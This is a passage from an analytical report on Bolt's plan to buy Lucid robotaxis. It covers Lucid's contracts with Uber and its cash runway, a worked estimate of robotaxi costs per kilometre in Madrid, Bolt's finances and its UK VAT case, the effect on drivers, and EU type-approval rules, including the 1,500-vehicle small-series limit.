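Lucid's agreements with Uber probably allow it to supply Bolt as well. The 2025 announcement, as published by O'Melveny, reserved Uber's cars for Uber's app, and in April 2026 Lucid described the 35,000 cars as "designed exclusively" for Uber's service. Both statements restrict the use of Uber's cars, but neither stops Lucid from building others for Bolt. Lucid's summary of the April contract mentions no ban on supplying other companies, although Lucid noted that the summary was incomplete. Lucid would also have been reckless to announce the Bolt plan if it broke a contract with its biggest robotaxi customer, so if the agreements do restrict such sales, Uber has probably consented.

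The phrase "designed exclusively" could still limit what the two versions share. If the roof housing for the sensors and the passenger screen belong to Uber's design, Lucid will have to develop others for Bolt. Uber is less likely to be able to reserve basic parts such as the backup brakes. The computers may also be similar, because Nuro's software in the Gravity runs on Nvidia's Thor, the chip also used in Hyperion.

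A shortage of cars could cause a more serious conflict. Suppose Lucid can build 6,000 Midsize robotaxis in 2029, and Uber and Bolt each want 4,000. Delivering late to Uber would put the purchase guarantee at risk, while Bolt has no announced order that it could enforce, so Lucid would probably build Uber's 4,000 first and leave Bolt with 2,000. Bolt could improve its position by signing a firm order with delivery dates, but it would then be committed to buying the cars.

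Bolt also has to tell Lucid how many cars it wants, when it wants them and what they must be able to do. This information would be useful to Uber, which owned 11.5% of Lucid in April, according to Electrek (2026). A minority shareholder has no general right to see another customer's plans, but Bolt would be wise to ask for strict confidentiality terms and a separate engineering team.

As a Lucid shareholder, Uber would gain a little from Bolt's purchases. If Lucid made $5,000 on each of 25,000 cars, Uber's share of the profit would be about $14 million. Uber could easily lose more than that to a stronger competitor in Europe. In October 2025, Uber set its own goal of 100,000 autonomous vehicles using Nvidia technology, including the Lucids, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

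Even so, Bolt is probably better off with Uber as a fellow customer. Uber's order gives Lucid a reason to develop a Midsize robotaxi even if Bolt never buys one, and Uber's interest in Europe gives Lucid a second reason to get the car approved there.

### Why Lucid wants fleet customers

Robotaxi orders would help Lucid with its main difficulty, finding enough buyers. Delivering Uber's and Bolt's 60,000 cars evenly over six years would add 10,000 sales a year, increasing Lucid's third-quarter pace of 15,200 a year by about two thirds.

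Fleet orders are also easier to plan for. With a delivery schedule agreed years ahead, Lucid could order parts in larger batches and avoid another build-up of unsold cars like the one in early 2026. Selling would also cost less, because one contract can cover thousands of cars and a fleet buyer does not need showrooms or much advertising.

Lucid's management argues that its cars are particularly well suited to robotaxi work. It told investors that efficient motors and backup steering and brakes help keep a car in service and lower its cost per mile, according to MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Kothari reported that the Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a charge and regain 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes, so it can spend more of the day carrying passengers.

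Lucid also avoids the cost of developing its own robotaxi software. It can build cars for Nuro's software and for Nvidia's, so it could keep selling to one customer if the other's software failed. In AllMind's *LCID Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management estimated that autonomy expands Lucid's potential market to $700 billion by 2035. All suppliers would compete for that total, so investors can infer very little from it about how much Lucid will win.

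### Why fleet sales may disappoint

A customer that buys thousands of cars can demand a low price. Suppose a Midsize robotaxi sells for $50,000 and costs $45,000 to build. A 6% discount would take $3,000 of Lucid's $5,000 profit. Lucid has not published prices for the Gravity or Midsize robotaxis, so outsiders cannot tell how large a discount it can afford. The ordinary Gravity starts at $81,750.

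Lucid would also depend on very few buyers. Uber or Bolt could postpone a year's deliveries with a single decision if its contract allowed it, whereas thousands of private customers are unlikely to stop buying in the same month. Both companies can also get robotaxis from others, since Uber already has Motional's cars and Bolt is working with Stellantis.

Finally, Lucid cannot control when the software is ready. Its factory might be able to build 500 robotaxis a month, but Uber would have little use for them until Nuro's software could drive them in enough cities. Until then, Lucid would have to pay for the idle capacity or use it to build cars for private buyers. In its August notice to investors, *Form 8-K* (2026), Lucid called the robotaxi programme a "must-win" project and listed the risk that it might not get the expected benefits from its partnerships with Uber, Nuro and Nvidia.

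### Lucid's results in the third quarter of 2026

Lucid delivered 3,806 cars in the third quarter and had $350 million in revenue. That revenue was slightly higher than a year earlier but 12% below what analysts expected, according to 24/7 Wall St. Lucid lost $2.74 per share, or $2.30 excluding items such as accounting charges on its preferred shares. Shareholders' equity was minus $2.1 billion, meaning that Lucid's debts plus the preferred shares it may have to buy back were worth more than everything it owned.

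Cash is the more urgent problem. Lucid used $1.04 billion more than it brought in during the quarter, according to *"لوسيد" تخفض استهلاكها النقدي 30 % وتزيد سيولتها 1.75 مليار دولار* (2026) in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية. That is about $273,000 for every car it delivered. This isn't the loss on each sale, because much of the money went to other things, including the Saudi factory and the Midsize platform, but it shows how far Lucid is from funding itself.

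Lucid used 30% less cash than in the second quarter and has achieved $800 million of the $1.4 billion in savings it planned for 2026. It expected $600 million to $800 million of the planned $1.4 billion to come from reducing its inventory. Selling off unsold cars saves cash only once, so Lucid will need other savings in 2027.

Profits from robotaxis would not fill a gap of this size. If Lucid made $5,000 on each of 50,000 Midsize robotaxis for Uber and Bolt, the $250 million would cover about three weeks of cash use at the third-quarter rate. Lucid needs the Cosmos to sell to private buyers. Uber's guarantee also depends indirectly on those sales, because it requires Lucid to keep building the ordinary Midsize cars.

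### How long the money lasts

Lucid had about $2 billion of liquidity (cash and similar assets plus money it is entitled to borrow) at the end of September. In November Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), Lucid's majority shareholder, increased its loan facility by $1.75 billion, raising the total to $3.75 billion. Lucid says this will last into the fourth quarter of 2027.

The PIF has now expanded the facility three times:

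| Date | Maximum loan |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | $750 million |
| November 2025 | About $2 billion |
| April 2026 | About $2.5 billion |
| November 2026 | About $4.25 billion |

By 24 August 2026, Lucid had borrowed $1.7 billion of this and could still borrow about $800 million, according to its August *Form 8-K* (2026). If it borrowed no more in September, about $2.55 billion of its $3.75 billion in liquidity was unused credit from the PIF.

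If Lucid kept spending at the third-quarter rate of $1.04 billion a quarter, $3.75 billion would last until about late August 2027. To reach October, it would have to spend no more than about $940 million a quarter on average, around 10% less, and it would then have nothing left. It may well manage this, because spending is already falling. But carmakers pay for parts and workers before they can sell a new model, so the Cosmos launch will push spending up at about the same time.

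If Cosmos production starts in July 2027, Lucid could have a few months of sales before its money runs out, but if it starts in December, the money may run out first. Even with a July start, selling 5,000 Cosmos cars for $50,000 each in the last quarter of 2027 would bring in only $250 million, less than a quarter of what Lucid used in the third quarter of 2026, and Lucid would still have to pay to build them. So Lucid will almost certainly need more money before the end of 2027, even if the launch goes well.

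Bolt needs Lucid to last much longer. On the earliest plausible schedule, Lucid would begin volume production for Bolt in spring 2029, about six quarters after its current money runs out. Even if it cut its cash use to $600 million a quarter, it would need $3.6 billion to cover those six quarters, almost as much as its total liquidity today. Under the terms Lucid disclosed in April, it also has to repay the PIF loan by 4 August 2029, a few months after the first large deliveries to Bolt.

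The PIF has strong reasons to keep funding Lucid. It owned 58% of the company in mid-2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to buy another $550 million of preferred shares. It also removed a requirement that Lucid keep a minimum amount of liquidity. The $1.75 billion it added to the loan in November exceeded Lucid's market value of about $1.4 billion at the time. A lender seeking only a financial return would probably have been more cautious. The PIF is a Saudi state fund, and the car factory Lucid is building in Saudi Arabia may matter to it as much as the share price.

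Uber is less likely to rescue Lucid. It paid about $8.32 a share for the stock it bought in April, and by 4 November the price had fallen 58% to $3.46.

If the PIF stopped lending, Lucid might reorganise its debts or find a new owner, and the Midsize platform could survive in either case. Bolt has announced no deposit or investment, so if the platform were cancelled now, Bolt would mainly lose time and engineering work. It would lose much more if this happened after it had bought several thousand cars, because it would need Lucid's spare parts and software updates for as long as it kept using the cars.

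## What it would take for Bolt to own and run the fleet

On an ordinary Bolt ride, the car usually belongs to the driver or to a fleet firm that rents it out. They pay for the car, its energy, insurance and repairs, and Bolt keeps a share of the fare. If nobody wants a ride, Bolt loses only its commission. With its own robotaxis, Bolt would keep the whole fare but would have to pay all these costs, even for idle cars.

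Bolt has some experience of owning vehicles. In a subsidiary's 2024 accounts, Bolt described a rental business that covers scooters, e-bikes and a car-sharing service, Bolt Drive. It has also bought the Danish taxi operator Viggo, according to Sacra. But rentals brought in only 8% of Bolt's revenue in 2025, and rental customers drive the vehicles themselves.

### What the operator has to provide

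Suppose Bolt runs 500 robotaxis in Madrid and each drives 200 km a day. At night they return to depots, where staff clean the seats and sensors, check for damage and plug the cars in. If each car uses 0.25 kWh per kilometre, including power for its computer, the fleet needs 25,000 kWh a night. Charging the cars in six hours takes a grid connection of just over 4 megawatts, which Bolt would have to arrange well before the cars arrive.

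The depots also have to be close to the passengers. A car that drives 10 km each way to its depot covers a tenth of its daily distance on that trip. The start-up Aseon Labs has raised $10 million to develop small pods, scattered around a city, that inspect, clean and charge robotaxis, according to the mobility newsletter #movingpeople.

During the day, Bolt needs remote assistants for cars that get stuck and crews to collect those that break down. An empty robotaxi has no driver to change a tyre or wait for a tow truck, so it may block the street until somebody arrives. If each car broke down once every 20,000 km, the Madrid fleet would have five breakdowns a day.

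Bolt would also need mechanics who can repair and realign the sensors, and insurance for the cars and any harm they cause. The day before the Lucid announcement, Browning reported that Waymo was working with Allianz on insurance ahead of its European launch. Bolt could hire contractors for much of this work, but would still have to pay for it.

### The cost per kilometre

Lucid has not published a price for the Bolt car, so any estimate is rough. Durán reported a Financial Times figure for Uber's first order that works out at about $100,000 per Gravity with its self-driving equipment, around $18,000 more than the ordinary car's starting price. Adding $18,000 to a $50,000 Midsize gives $68,000, or about €58,000 at €0.86 to the dollar. Import duty would raise this to roughly €64,000, and delivery and preparation might bring it to €70,000. The equipment may cost much more than $18,000, because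 Uber probably got a discount on the cars.

At €70,000 each, 25,000 cars would cost €1.75 billion.

The example below assumes that each car lasts five years, has no resale value afterwards, and drives 200 km a day on 350 days a year. It also assumes that the cars drive 40% of that distance without a passenger, a somewhat smaller share than Waymo's cars do in California. The running costs are assumptions too.

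| Yearly cost of one car | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | €70,000 over five years | €14,000 |
| Interest | 8% on half the price, the average amount still owed | €2,800 |
| Electricity | 0.25 kWh per km at €0.20 per kWh | €3,500 |
| Insurance | Fixed yearly premium | €2,800 |
| Repairs, tyres and roadside recovery | €0.08 per km | €5,600 |
| Cleaning, charging staff and depot rent | €16 per day | €5,600 |
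| Remote assistance | One assistant per 20 cars, 16 hours a day at €25 an hour | €7,000 |
| Driving software and mobile data | €0.05 per km | €3,500 |
| **Total** | | **€44,800** |

The car drives 70,000 km a year, so it costs €0.64 per kilometre. Passengers pay for only 42,000 of those kilometres, which raises the cost to €1.07 per paid kilometre.

A Madrid taxi charges roughly €2.50 to start and €1.30 per kilometre on a weekday, so the fare for a 5 km trip is about €9, or €8.18 without the 10% VAT. The same trip would cost Bolt €5.33 with a robotaxi. That leaves €2.85 for customer support, head office and profit, or for a lower fare.

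However, Bolt already earns money on such a trip without buying a car. If it keeps 20% of the fare, it earns €1.64 when a human drives, so the robotaxi brings in only €1.21 more per trip. At 24 trips per car per day, 25,000 cars would bring in about €250 million more a year. That is many times Bolt's present profit, but it depends on keeping the cars busy.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

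| Assumption | Unfavourable case | Favourable case | Cost per paid km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per day | 100 km | 300 km | €1.83 to €0.81 |
| Cars per remote assistant | 5 | 40 | €1.57 to €0.98 |
| Service life | 3 years | 7 years | €1.29 to €0.97 |
| Share of driving without a passenger | 50% | 25% | €1.28 to €0.85 |
| Purchase price | €100,000 | €50,000 | €1.24 to €0.95 |

Within these ranges, daily distance matters most. At 100 km a day, the 5 km trip costs Bolt €9.17, more than the passenger pays before VAT. The car has to drive about 115 km a day to cover its costs and about 150 km, or 18 trips, to earn Bolt more than a human driver does. A €30,000 increase in the price of the car adds only 17 cents per paid kilometre. Bolt should therefore worry more about where and when the cars are allowed to drive than about getting the lowest price from Lucid.

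The comparison may be too favorable to robotaxis, because app-based rides can be cheaper than taxis at quiet times and new fleets often need far more staff per car than mature ones. Existing operators have also struggled to make money. Pony.ai lost $76.8 million in 2025 on revenue of $90 million, and its first profitable quarter came mainly from a gain on an investment, EVMagz reported.

### What Bolt can afford

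Bolt made its first annual net profit in 2025, after 13 years in business, according to Logistikauudised's *Bolt jõudis esmakordselt kasumisse* (2026). The profit was tiny for a company of its size:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €1.99 billion | €2.27 billion |
| Operating result | −€87.7 million | €19.5 million |
| Net result | −€102.6 million | €0.9 million |
| Cash from operations | €53.1 million | €77 million |

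The 2025 cash flow figure comes from Browning's *Bolt reports first-ever annual net profit of €920,000 in 2025*. That cash would pay for 1,100 robotaxis at €70,000 each if Bolt spent it on nothing else. At that rate, buying all 25,000 would take nearly 23 years. Uber has about 20 times Bolt's revenue, so it can take this kind of risk much more easily.

A British tax dispute has made Bolt's position worse. Bolt argued that it should pay 20% VAT only on its margin, not on the whole fare, according to Деловые ведомости's *Bolt проиграл налоговой службе Великобритании спор на 220 млн евро* (2026). In June 2026 a London appeals court disagreed because it did not consider Bolt's services comparable to a travel agent's, Law360's *Ride App Bolt Can't Cut £190M VAT Bill After All, Court Rules* reported. In October the Supreme Court refused to hear Bolt's appeal, according to Law360's *Bolt Refused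 Chance To Appeal £190M VAT Ruling*.

The estimated bill is £190 million, or about €220 million, enough to buy roughly 3,100 robotaxis. #movingpeople expects the bill to keep Bolt from making a net profit in 2026, though the effect depends on how much Bolt had already set aside.

Bolt will therefore need outside money. Its investors have provided large sums before, including €628 million in January 2022, enough for almost 9,000 cars in the example. A stock market listing could raise more. According to Via Baltica's *Estonia*, Bolt had planned to go public in 2025 but postponed this to wait for favourable market conditions. In November 2026, in Euronews' *Robotaxis and stock exchanges* (2026), Villig was still discussing plans to list and whether the United States might be a more attractive place to do so than Europe.

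The robotaxi plan could make it harder for Bolt to sell shares in a listing, because the company would have thinner margins and much more debt. Bolt kept 63.4% of its 2025 revenue after the direct costs of its services. In the Madrid example, it would keep only 35% of a robotaxi fare after paying for the car and its running costs, though each trip would bring in more euros.

Bolt doesn't need all €1.75 billion at once. If it received 500 cars in the first year and 2,500 in the second, it would need €35 million and then €175 million. It could probably pay for the first batch itself, and lenders could use the results from those cars to estimate what the rest might earn. At 200 km a day, each car would earn about €41,000 a year after running costs but before head-office costs, enough to cover its purchase price in under two years. At 100 km a day, it would earn about €12,700 a year on the same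 basis and wear out before covering its price.

Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told Axios' *Future of Mobility* that banks and private equity firms will provide plenty of money once operators have proved how much a car can earn per day. He may well be right, but Bolt has to run its first few hundred cars before it can offer that proof.

### Leasing, a fleet company or outside owners

Bolt could lease the cars from a company that would buy them and charge Bolt a monthly fee, so Bolt would need much less money at the start. The German company FINN offers drivers similar subscriptions for ordinary cars. It has more than 50,000 subscribers and annual revenue of over €300 million, #movingpeople reported, or about €6,000 per subscriber.

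A robotaxi would cost far more to lease. In the example, the purchase price and interest come to €16,800 a year, before the leasing company's profit. Leasing companies also rely on selling the car afterwards, and nobody knows what a five-year-old Lucid robotaxi will be worth. The car may be worth very little if its computer is too old for new driving software. A cautious leasing company would charge Bolt for that risk or ask it to guarantee a resale price.

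A second possibility is a separate fleet company that owns the cars and receives their fares. Bolt did something similar in October 2026, when it moved its scooter and e-bike rentals into a separate company to make decisions faster and more independently, according to Деловые ведомости's *Bolt выделил бизнес по прокату самокатов в отдельную компанию* (2026).

A robotaxi company could borrow against its cars and bring in its own investors. If lenders provided 70% of the €1.75 billion, shareholders would have to find €525 million, and Bolt could put in as little as half of that and keep control. If the venture failed, the lenders could take the cars but not Bolt's ride-hailing business, unless Bolt had guaranteed the loans. They would therefore probably want a guarantee for the first batches of cars.

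Outside owners could also buy the cars and offer them through Bolt's app. Uber has mostly worked this way, with the developers of the self-driving systems owning and running the cars, though Fortune (2026) described it as moving towards its own fleet. Even some of Uber's Lucids will belong to "third-party fleet partners", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Bolt already uses other companies' vehicles. It works with Dubai's taxi company and offers 20,000 cars from the car-sharing firm Miles in Germany, according to Raison's *Bolt publishes 2024 financial results* (2025).

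Bolt would need the least capital if outside owners held the fleet, but it would give up some of the control that makes ownership attractive to Villig. The owners would probably want a guaranteed minimum income per car in return for an exclusive contract, and that guarantee would put part of the risk back on Bolt.

### When demand falls

The main objection to ownership is that Bolt would have to pay for idle cars. Suppose it bought extra robotaxis only for Friday and Saturday nights, and each drove 60 km on those nights. Even if the cars needed no cleaning or remote assistance during the rest of the week, each paid kilometre would cost about €6, because the purchase price, interest and insurance would be spread over so few trips. A human driver's share of the Madrid fare is about €1.31 per kilometre.

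On these numbers, using human drivers at peak times is clearly cheaper. Bolt could also offer discounts to fill quiet hours. In 2024 customers used passes for nearly half of its scooter rides, and a robotaxi pass valid only on weekday mornings might work similarly.

Human drivers would not help if demand fell everywhere at once. Uber's rides business shrank by about 80% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and its drivers bore much of the loss. If Bolt owned all 25,000 cars, the purchase price, interest and insurance would come to €41 million a month even if every car stayed parked, more than twice Bolt's operating profit for the whole of 2025. Leasing the cars for several years would not remove this risk. The safest approach is to buy them in small batches, though this would make it harder to negotiate a good price with Lucid.

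### What would happen to drivers

If each of the 25,000 cars completed 24 trips a day, the fleet would provide 600,000 trips a day, or 4.2 million a week. A driver who completes 15 trips per shift and works five days a week provides 75, so the fleet would do the work of about 56,000 full-time drivers. This is a small share of the 4.5 million drivers and couriers on Bolt's platform, but many of those work only occasionally, and the lost work would be concentrated in the cities with robotaxis. Lower fares might also create some new trips, so not every robotaxi trip would replace one by a human driver.

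The fleet would also create jobs. With the staffing in the example, Bolt or its contractors would need about 4,100 remote assistants. If each car needed half an hour of cleaning and charging a day and 40 hours of repairs a year, that would add about 3,200 jobs. Together, these would come to roughly one new job for every eight drivers replaced, and a driver in Madrid might not be able to take one in a control room elsewhere.

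John Leonard, David Mindell and Erik Stayton of MIT argued in 2020 that automation would spread gradually and that people would remain essential to running the vehicles, in both old and new roles. A gradual spread would give governments time to retrain drivers, but robotaxi fleets have grown quickly since then. In Boston in 2025, the Teamsters, an American union, supported a rule that would require a human safety operator in every driverless car. An operator at €15 an hour would add €2 per paid kilometre in the Madrid example and nearly triple the cost, so no robotaxi service could compete with ordinary taxis on price.

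Bolt needs drivers at peak times, so it has its own reason to care how they fare. Suppose a driver takes in €900 a week, of which €300 comes from Friday and Saturday nights. If robotaxis take most of the other trips, the remaining €300 may not justify keeping a car, and many drivers will leave. Bolt would then have to pay more to attract them at weekends. Even if it paid 50% more, a human driver would cost about €1.96 per kilometre, a third as much as a robotaxi bought for those nights.

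## European Union approval of driverless vehicles

Bolt cannot use its planned 25,000 robotaxis until an authority has approved their design. EU law allows driverless cars to carry passengers, but at most 1,500 of each type can enter service each year. This small-series limit still applied to robotaxis in early December 2026. Unless the EU lifts it, Bolt cannot build its planned fleet around a single model.

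### How a car gets type approval

Type approval certifies a design, so the maker can then sell identical cars without an inspector examining each one. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the procedure for a Lucid robotaxi would have five main steps:

1. Lucid applies to the approval authority of one member state, such as Germany or the Netherlands, and hands over a technical description of the car. It may not apply for the same type in two countries.
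2. The authority, or a testing company that it has appointed, tests sample cars against the rules.
3. The authority checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the samples. For Lucid, this means its plant in Saudi Arabia.
4. The authority issues the approval and informs the other member states.
5. Lucid supplies a certificate with every car, stating that it matches the approved design. Bolt uses the certificate to register the car.

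Other member states have to accept this certificate, so one approval is valid in all 27 countries. If the Dutch authority approves the car, Spain cannot make Lucid repeat the crash tests before Bolt registers it in Madrid. A country that finds a serious safety risk can restrict the cars, but it must justify the restriction to the Commission and the other member states.

Approval of a whole car depends on many smaller approvals, for its brakes, seat belts, lights and so on. A robotaxi also needs approval for its automated driving system.

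### Approval and permission to operate

Type approval covers the car's design but does not give Bolt the right to run a taxi service with it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the rules for approving automated driving systems, leaves member states the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport. Spain could therefore be required to register an approved Lucid but still forbid Bolt to send it out without a driver. *Implementation of EU 2022/1426*, a report for national regulators, notes that countries also need to amend their own laws.

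A country can also let a company test a few prototypes on public roads before the design has EU approval. Bolt's five cars in Luxembourg run on a permit for scientific testing, so they are not evidence that any of Bolt's robotaxis is close to type approval.

### What Lucid would have to prove

The 2022 rules cover driverless vehicles for three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route between fixed points, and parking themselves. A robotaxi service in central Madrid would fall under the first use, and a shuttle between an airport and a railway station could fall under the second. The manufacturer has to set out the operational design domain in its application.

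The manufacturer applies for approval, so Lucid would be mainly responsible for proving that the car is safe, although Nvidia writes the driving software and Bolt runs the fleet. Lucid would need a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and correcting hazards from the first design until the last car is scrapped. For example, if a supplier changes the coating on a camera lens, someone has to check whether the software still detects cyclists at night. The authority audits these procedures and also tests the car.

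The Commission tightened this duty in March 2026 by requiring manufacturers to make arrangements with the other organisations involved in developing, building and deploying the system. Lucid would need such arrangements with Nvidia and Bolt. For example, if Bolt's cleaners noticed sensor covers cracking in frost, the news would have to reach the engineers who could decide whether to keep the cars in the depot.

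Lucid's finances also matter because a manufacturer has to manage the safety of its automated driving system for as long as the cars are in use. If Lucid went bankrupt, Bolt would need another company to take over that work, and probably the approval too.

#### How safe is safe enough

A driverless car must not expose passengers or other road users to more risk than a human-driven car in a comparable service. The manufacturer proposes the criteria for showing this. A footnote to the 2022 rules gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. At an average speed of 20 km/h, that is one death per 200 million km.

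Lucid's safety case would have to cover three groups of traffic situations:

| Kind of scenario | Meaning | Example with a parked van |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary, foreseeable traffic | The car passes the van and leaves room for a cyclist it can see |
| Critical | Rare or difficult events that call for an emergency response | A hidden cyclist rides out from behind the van |
| Failure | A fault in the driving system or the car | A front camera fails as the car reaches the van |

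Lucid would choose the scenarios and submit the results. The authority checks whether the simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence. It also has the car tested on a track and on public roads, where inspectors can see how it handles unstaged traffic.

Much of this requires judgement, so two national authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. To reduce that risk, the Commission has published an interpretation of the rules, drafted with national experts, that includes worked examples, according to CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*.

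Under the requirements, a car that has to stop because of a fault or because it is leaving its domain should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres, twice as far as in an emergency stop, which gives the driver behind more time to react. The car can brake harder if the failure is severe.

Remote assistants may not drive the car. When it is stationary, they can confirm a manoeuvre it proposes or ask it to move to a nearby place at up to 6 km/h. If Bolt uses remote assistants, passengers must be able to call them over an audio and video link. Passengers must also have a way to make the car stop.

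The system has to follow the traffic rules of each country where it operates. Even with an approval from the Netherlands, Lucid would still have to make the car follow Spanish rules in Spain. If a collision is unavoidable, the system may not choose between people based on personal characteristics or prioritize passengers' lives over those of people outside the car.

#### After launch

An approved car has to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests for remote assistance, along with the time, position and software version for each. The manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports safety data to the approval authority.

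Engineers might find from the records that one software version makes emergency stops twice as often as the last one at a particular kind of junction, and could then look for the cause before anybody is hurt. If the correction changes something that the approval covers, the authority has to deal with the change before engineers can send it to the cars. Nvidia will want to improve its software often, so Lucid and the authority will need a quick way to assess updates.

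### The small-series limit

*Small series and end-of-series limits (2020)*, an annex to the 2018 regulation, sets the limit for passenger cars with small-series approval. No more than 1,500 "units of one type of vehicle" may be registered, put on the market or put into service in the Union each year.

Small-series approval was originally useful mainly to makers of sports cars and other rare vehicles, who would struggle to pay for every test required of mass-produced cars. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) adapted the scheme to driverless vehicles, because many older rules assume that there is a driver. For example, the warning about a passenger's unfastened seat belt, which normally goes to the driver, has to go to the automated driving system and any remote assistant. Electric windows have to reverse by themselves when they meet an obstacle,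 because there is no driver with a master switch.

Lucid could avoid some of these complications by keeping the steering wheel and pedals. The car would then count as a "dual mode" vehicle, which can be driven manually or run driverless but can switch between the two only when stationary. That would suit a robotaxi based on the Cosmos or the Earth. The limit of 1,500 also applies to dual-mode cars.

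With one type, Bolt could register 1,500 cars a year and would need 16.7 years (25,000 ÷ 1,500) to register 25,000. The first cars would wear out long before the last ones arrived. If each car lasted five years, from the sixth year Bolt would scrap 1,500 cars a year and register 1,500 new ones, so the fleet would never grow beyond 7,500.

| Number of types | Cars a year | Years to register 25,000 | Largest fleet if cars last five years |
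|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 16.7 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 8.3 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 5.6 | 22,500 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 4.2 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 7,500 | 3.3 | 37,500 |

Bolt would therefore need at least four types to have 25,000 cars on the road at once.

The limit also covers all cars of one type, whoever buys them. Uber also wants Lucid robotaxis in Europe, and if its Midsize cars were of the same type as Bolt's, the two companies would have to share the 1,500. With an equal split, Bolt would get 750 a year and its fleet would stop growing at 3,750. Cars in London would not count toward the limit, because the United Kingdom is outside the EU.

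### Whether variants count as separate types

Lucid cannot get another 1,500 cars by changing the colour, the seats or the name, because the limit applies to each type of car. In the annexes to their 2018 regulation, the European Parliament and Council defined a type of passenger car mainly by its manufacturer and the essential structure of its body. A type can have several variants, which differ in features such as the number of doors or driven axles, and each variant can have versions that differ in power, weight or number of seats. The four-wheel-drive and rear-wheel-drive Cosmos would be two variants of one type, so both would count towards the same 1,500.

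Different sensors probably would not create a separate type of vehicle either. The 2022 rules separately define a type "with regard to the ADS" (automated driving system), based on the system's design and on features of the car that strongly affect how the system performs. If Lucid added a second lidar, it might need a new approval for the driving system. But the limit applies to types of vehicle, and the car would still have the same maker and body. For the same reason, Uber's use of Nuro's software would probably not make its cars a separate type.

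Because their bodies differ, Lucid could probably have the Cosmos and the Earth approved as two types, which would allow 3,000 cars a year in total. A manufacturer may group cars with different bodies into one type if they share the floor and the front structure, but it does not have to. The two-seat Lunar, if Lucid ever builds it, could be a third type.

Each type needs its own application and tests. This should be fairly cheap for the Earth, which will share nearly all its parts with the Cosmos, and much harder for the Lunar, which has no steering wheel. An authority would probably also object if Lucid changed a few body panels only to get round the limit. Lucid has announced no fourth or fifth Midsize model, so it cannot realistically reach the 3.3 years in the table with these cars alone.

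Bolt could add more vehicles through its other suppliers. A Stellantis van with the same driving software, for example, would have its own limit of 1,500 vehicles a year. That could help Bolt reach its goal of 100,000 autonomous vehicles, but not its target for Lucids.

### Parking came first

In 2022 the European Commission planned to adopt rules for approving driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers by July 2024, but it missed that date. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March 2026, prepared for the limit on numbers to be lifted only for automated valet parking. With this function, the driver gets out at the entrance to a car park and the car finds a space by itself.

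The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), published on 2 June, completed the change by adding valet parking to the list of requirements for cars built in unlimited series. It contains no such entry for cars that carry passengers around a city, so the limit still applies to robotaxis.

The Commission had good reasons to begin with parking. The cars stay inside a car park and may go no faster than 30 km/h, and the technology was ready for mass production. By then, international rules on steering and braking also covered cars that can drive with or without a person. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) described the change as a shift from pilot projects to commercial use.

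The Commission wrote that it was lifting the limit "starting with" parking, which suggests it intends to go further. Neither of the two 2026 regulations sets a date for robotaxis. Related work by politicians will not necessarily raise the limit. In June, France, Germany, Italy and 14 other countries agreed to coordinate tests of autonomous vehicles across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). That should make it easier to test a Lucid in several countries, but the limit does not restrict test cars. Members of the European Parliament are also working on a package to simplify vehicle rules, with a vote due in December. The measures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) concern small electric cars and safety equipment.

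### The UN regulation

The United Nations has moved faster. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system, much as they do under the EU's rules. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as No. 185 and reports that it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

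After the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Objections from that many countries are unlikely, since governments have just negotiated the text.

The regulation could benefit Bolt in two ways. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals of automated driving systems, which could save Lucid from repeating tests in places such as Turkey and the United Kingdom. Preventing each country from setting its own rules was one of the main aims, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation also gives the Commission an agreed technical basis for allowing robotaxis in unlimited numbers.

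A UN approval would not remove the EU's limit by itself, because it would cover Lucid's automated driving system, while the limit applies to the whole car. The Commission would still have to add robotaxis to its list for unlimited series, as it did with valet parking.

Older rules on brakes, seats and lights also need to be adapted for driverless cars. The forum wanted to finish this by June 2026 as well, according to minutes that GlobalAutoRegs published. Before the June session, the Council of the EU listed possible changes to more than 90 UN regulations, though not all concerned automated driving.

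The parking rules give a rough idea of how long the Commission might take. *Kommissionens delegerade förordning (EU) …/…* (2026), in the Swedish text of its explanatory memorandum, lists a first meeting with national experts and industry on 5 December 2024. The change took effect on 22 June 2026, about 18 months later. If the Commission began work on robotaxis when the UN regulation takes effect and needed the same time, it could lift the limit in about August 2028. Robotaxis are more dangerous than cars moving slowly around a car park, and they threaten drivers' jobs, so a date in 2029 or 2030 seems more likely.

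Even that might not delay Bolt much, because Lucid is unlikely to start volume production for Bolt before spring 2029. On the illustrative schedule of 500 cars in 2028 and 2,500 in 2029, the limit would have no effect until 2029, when it would hold back 1,000 cars if Bolt used only one type. But if the limit were still in place at the end of 2032, Bolt would have 6,500 cars instead of 25,000.

### Other routes to approval

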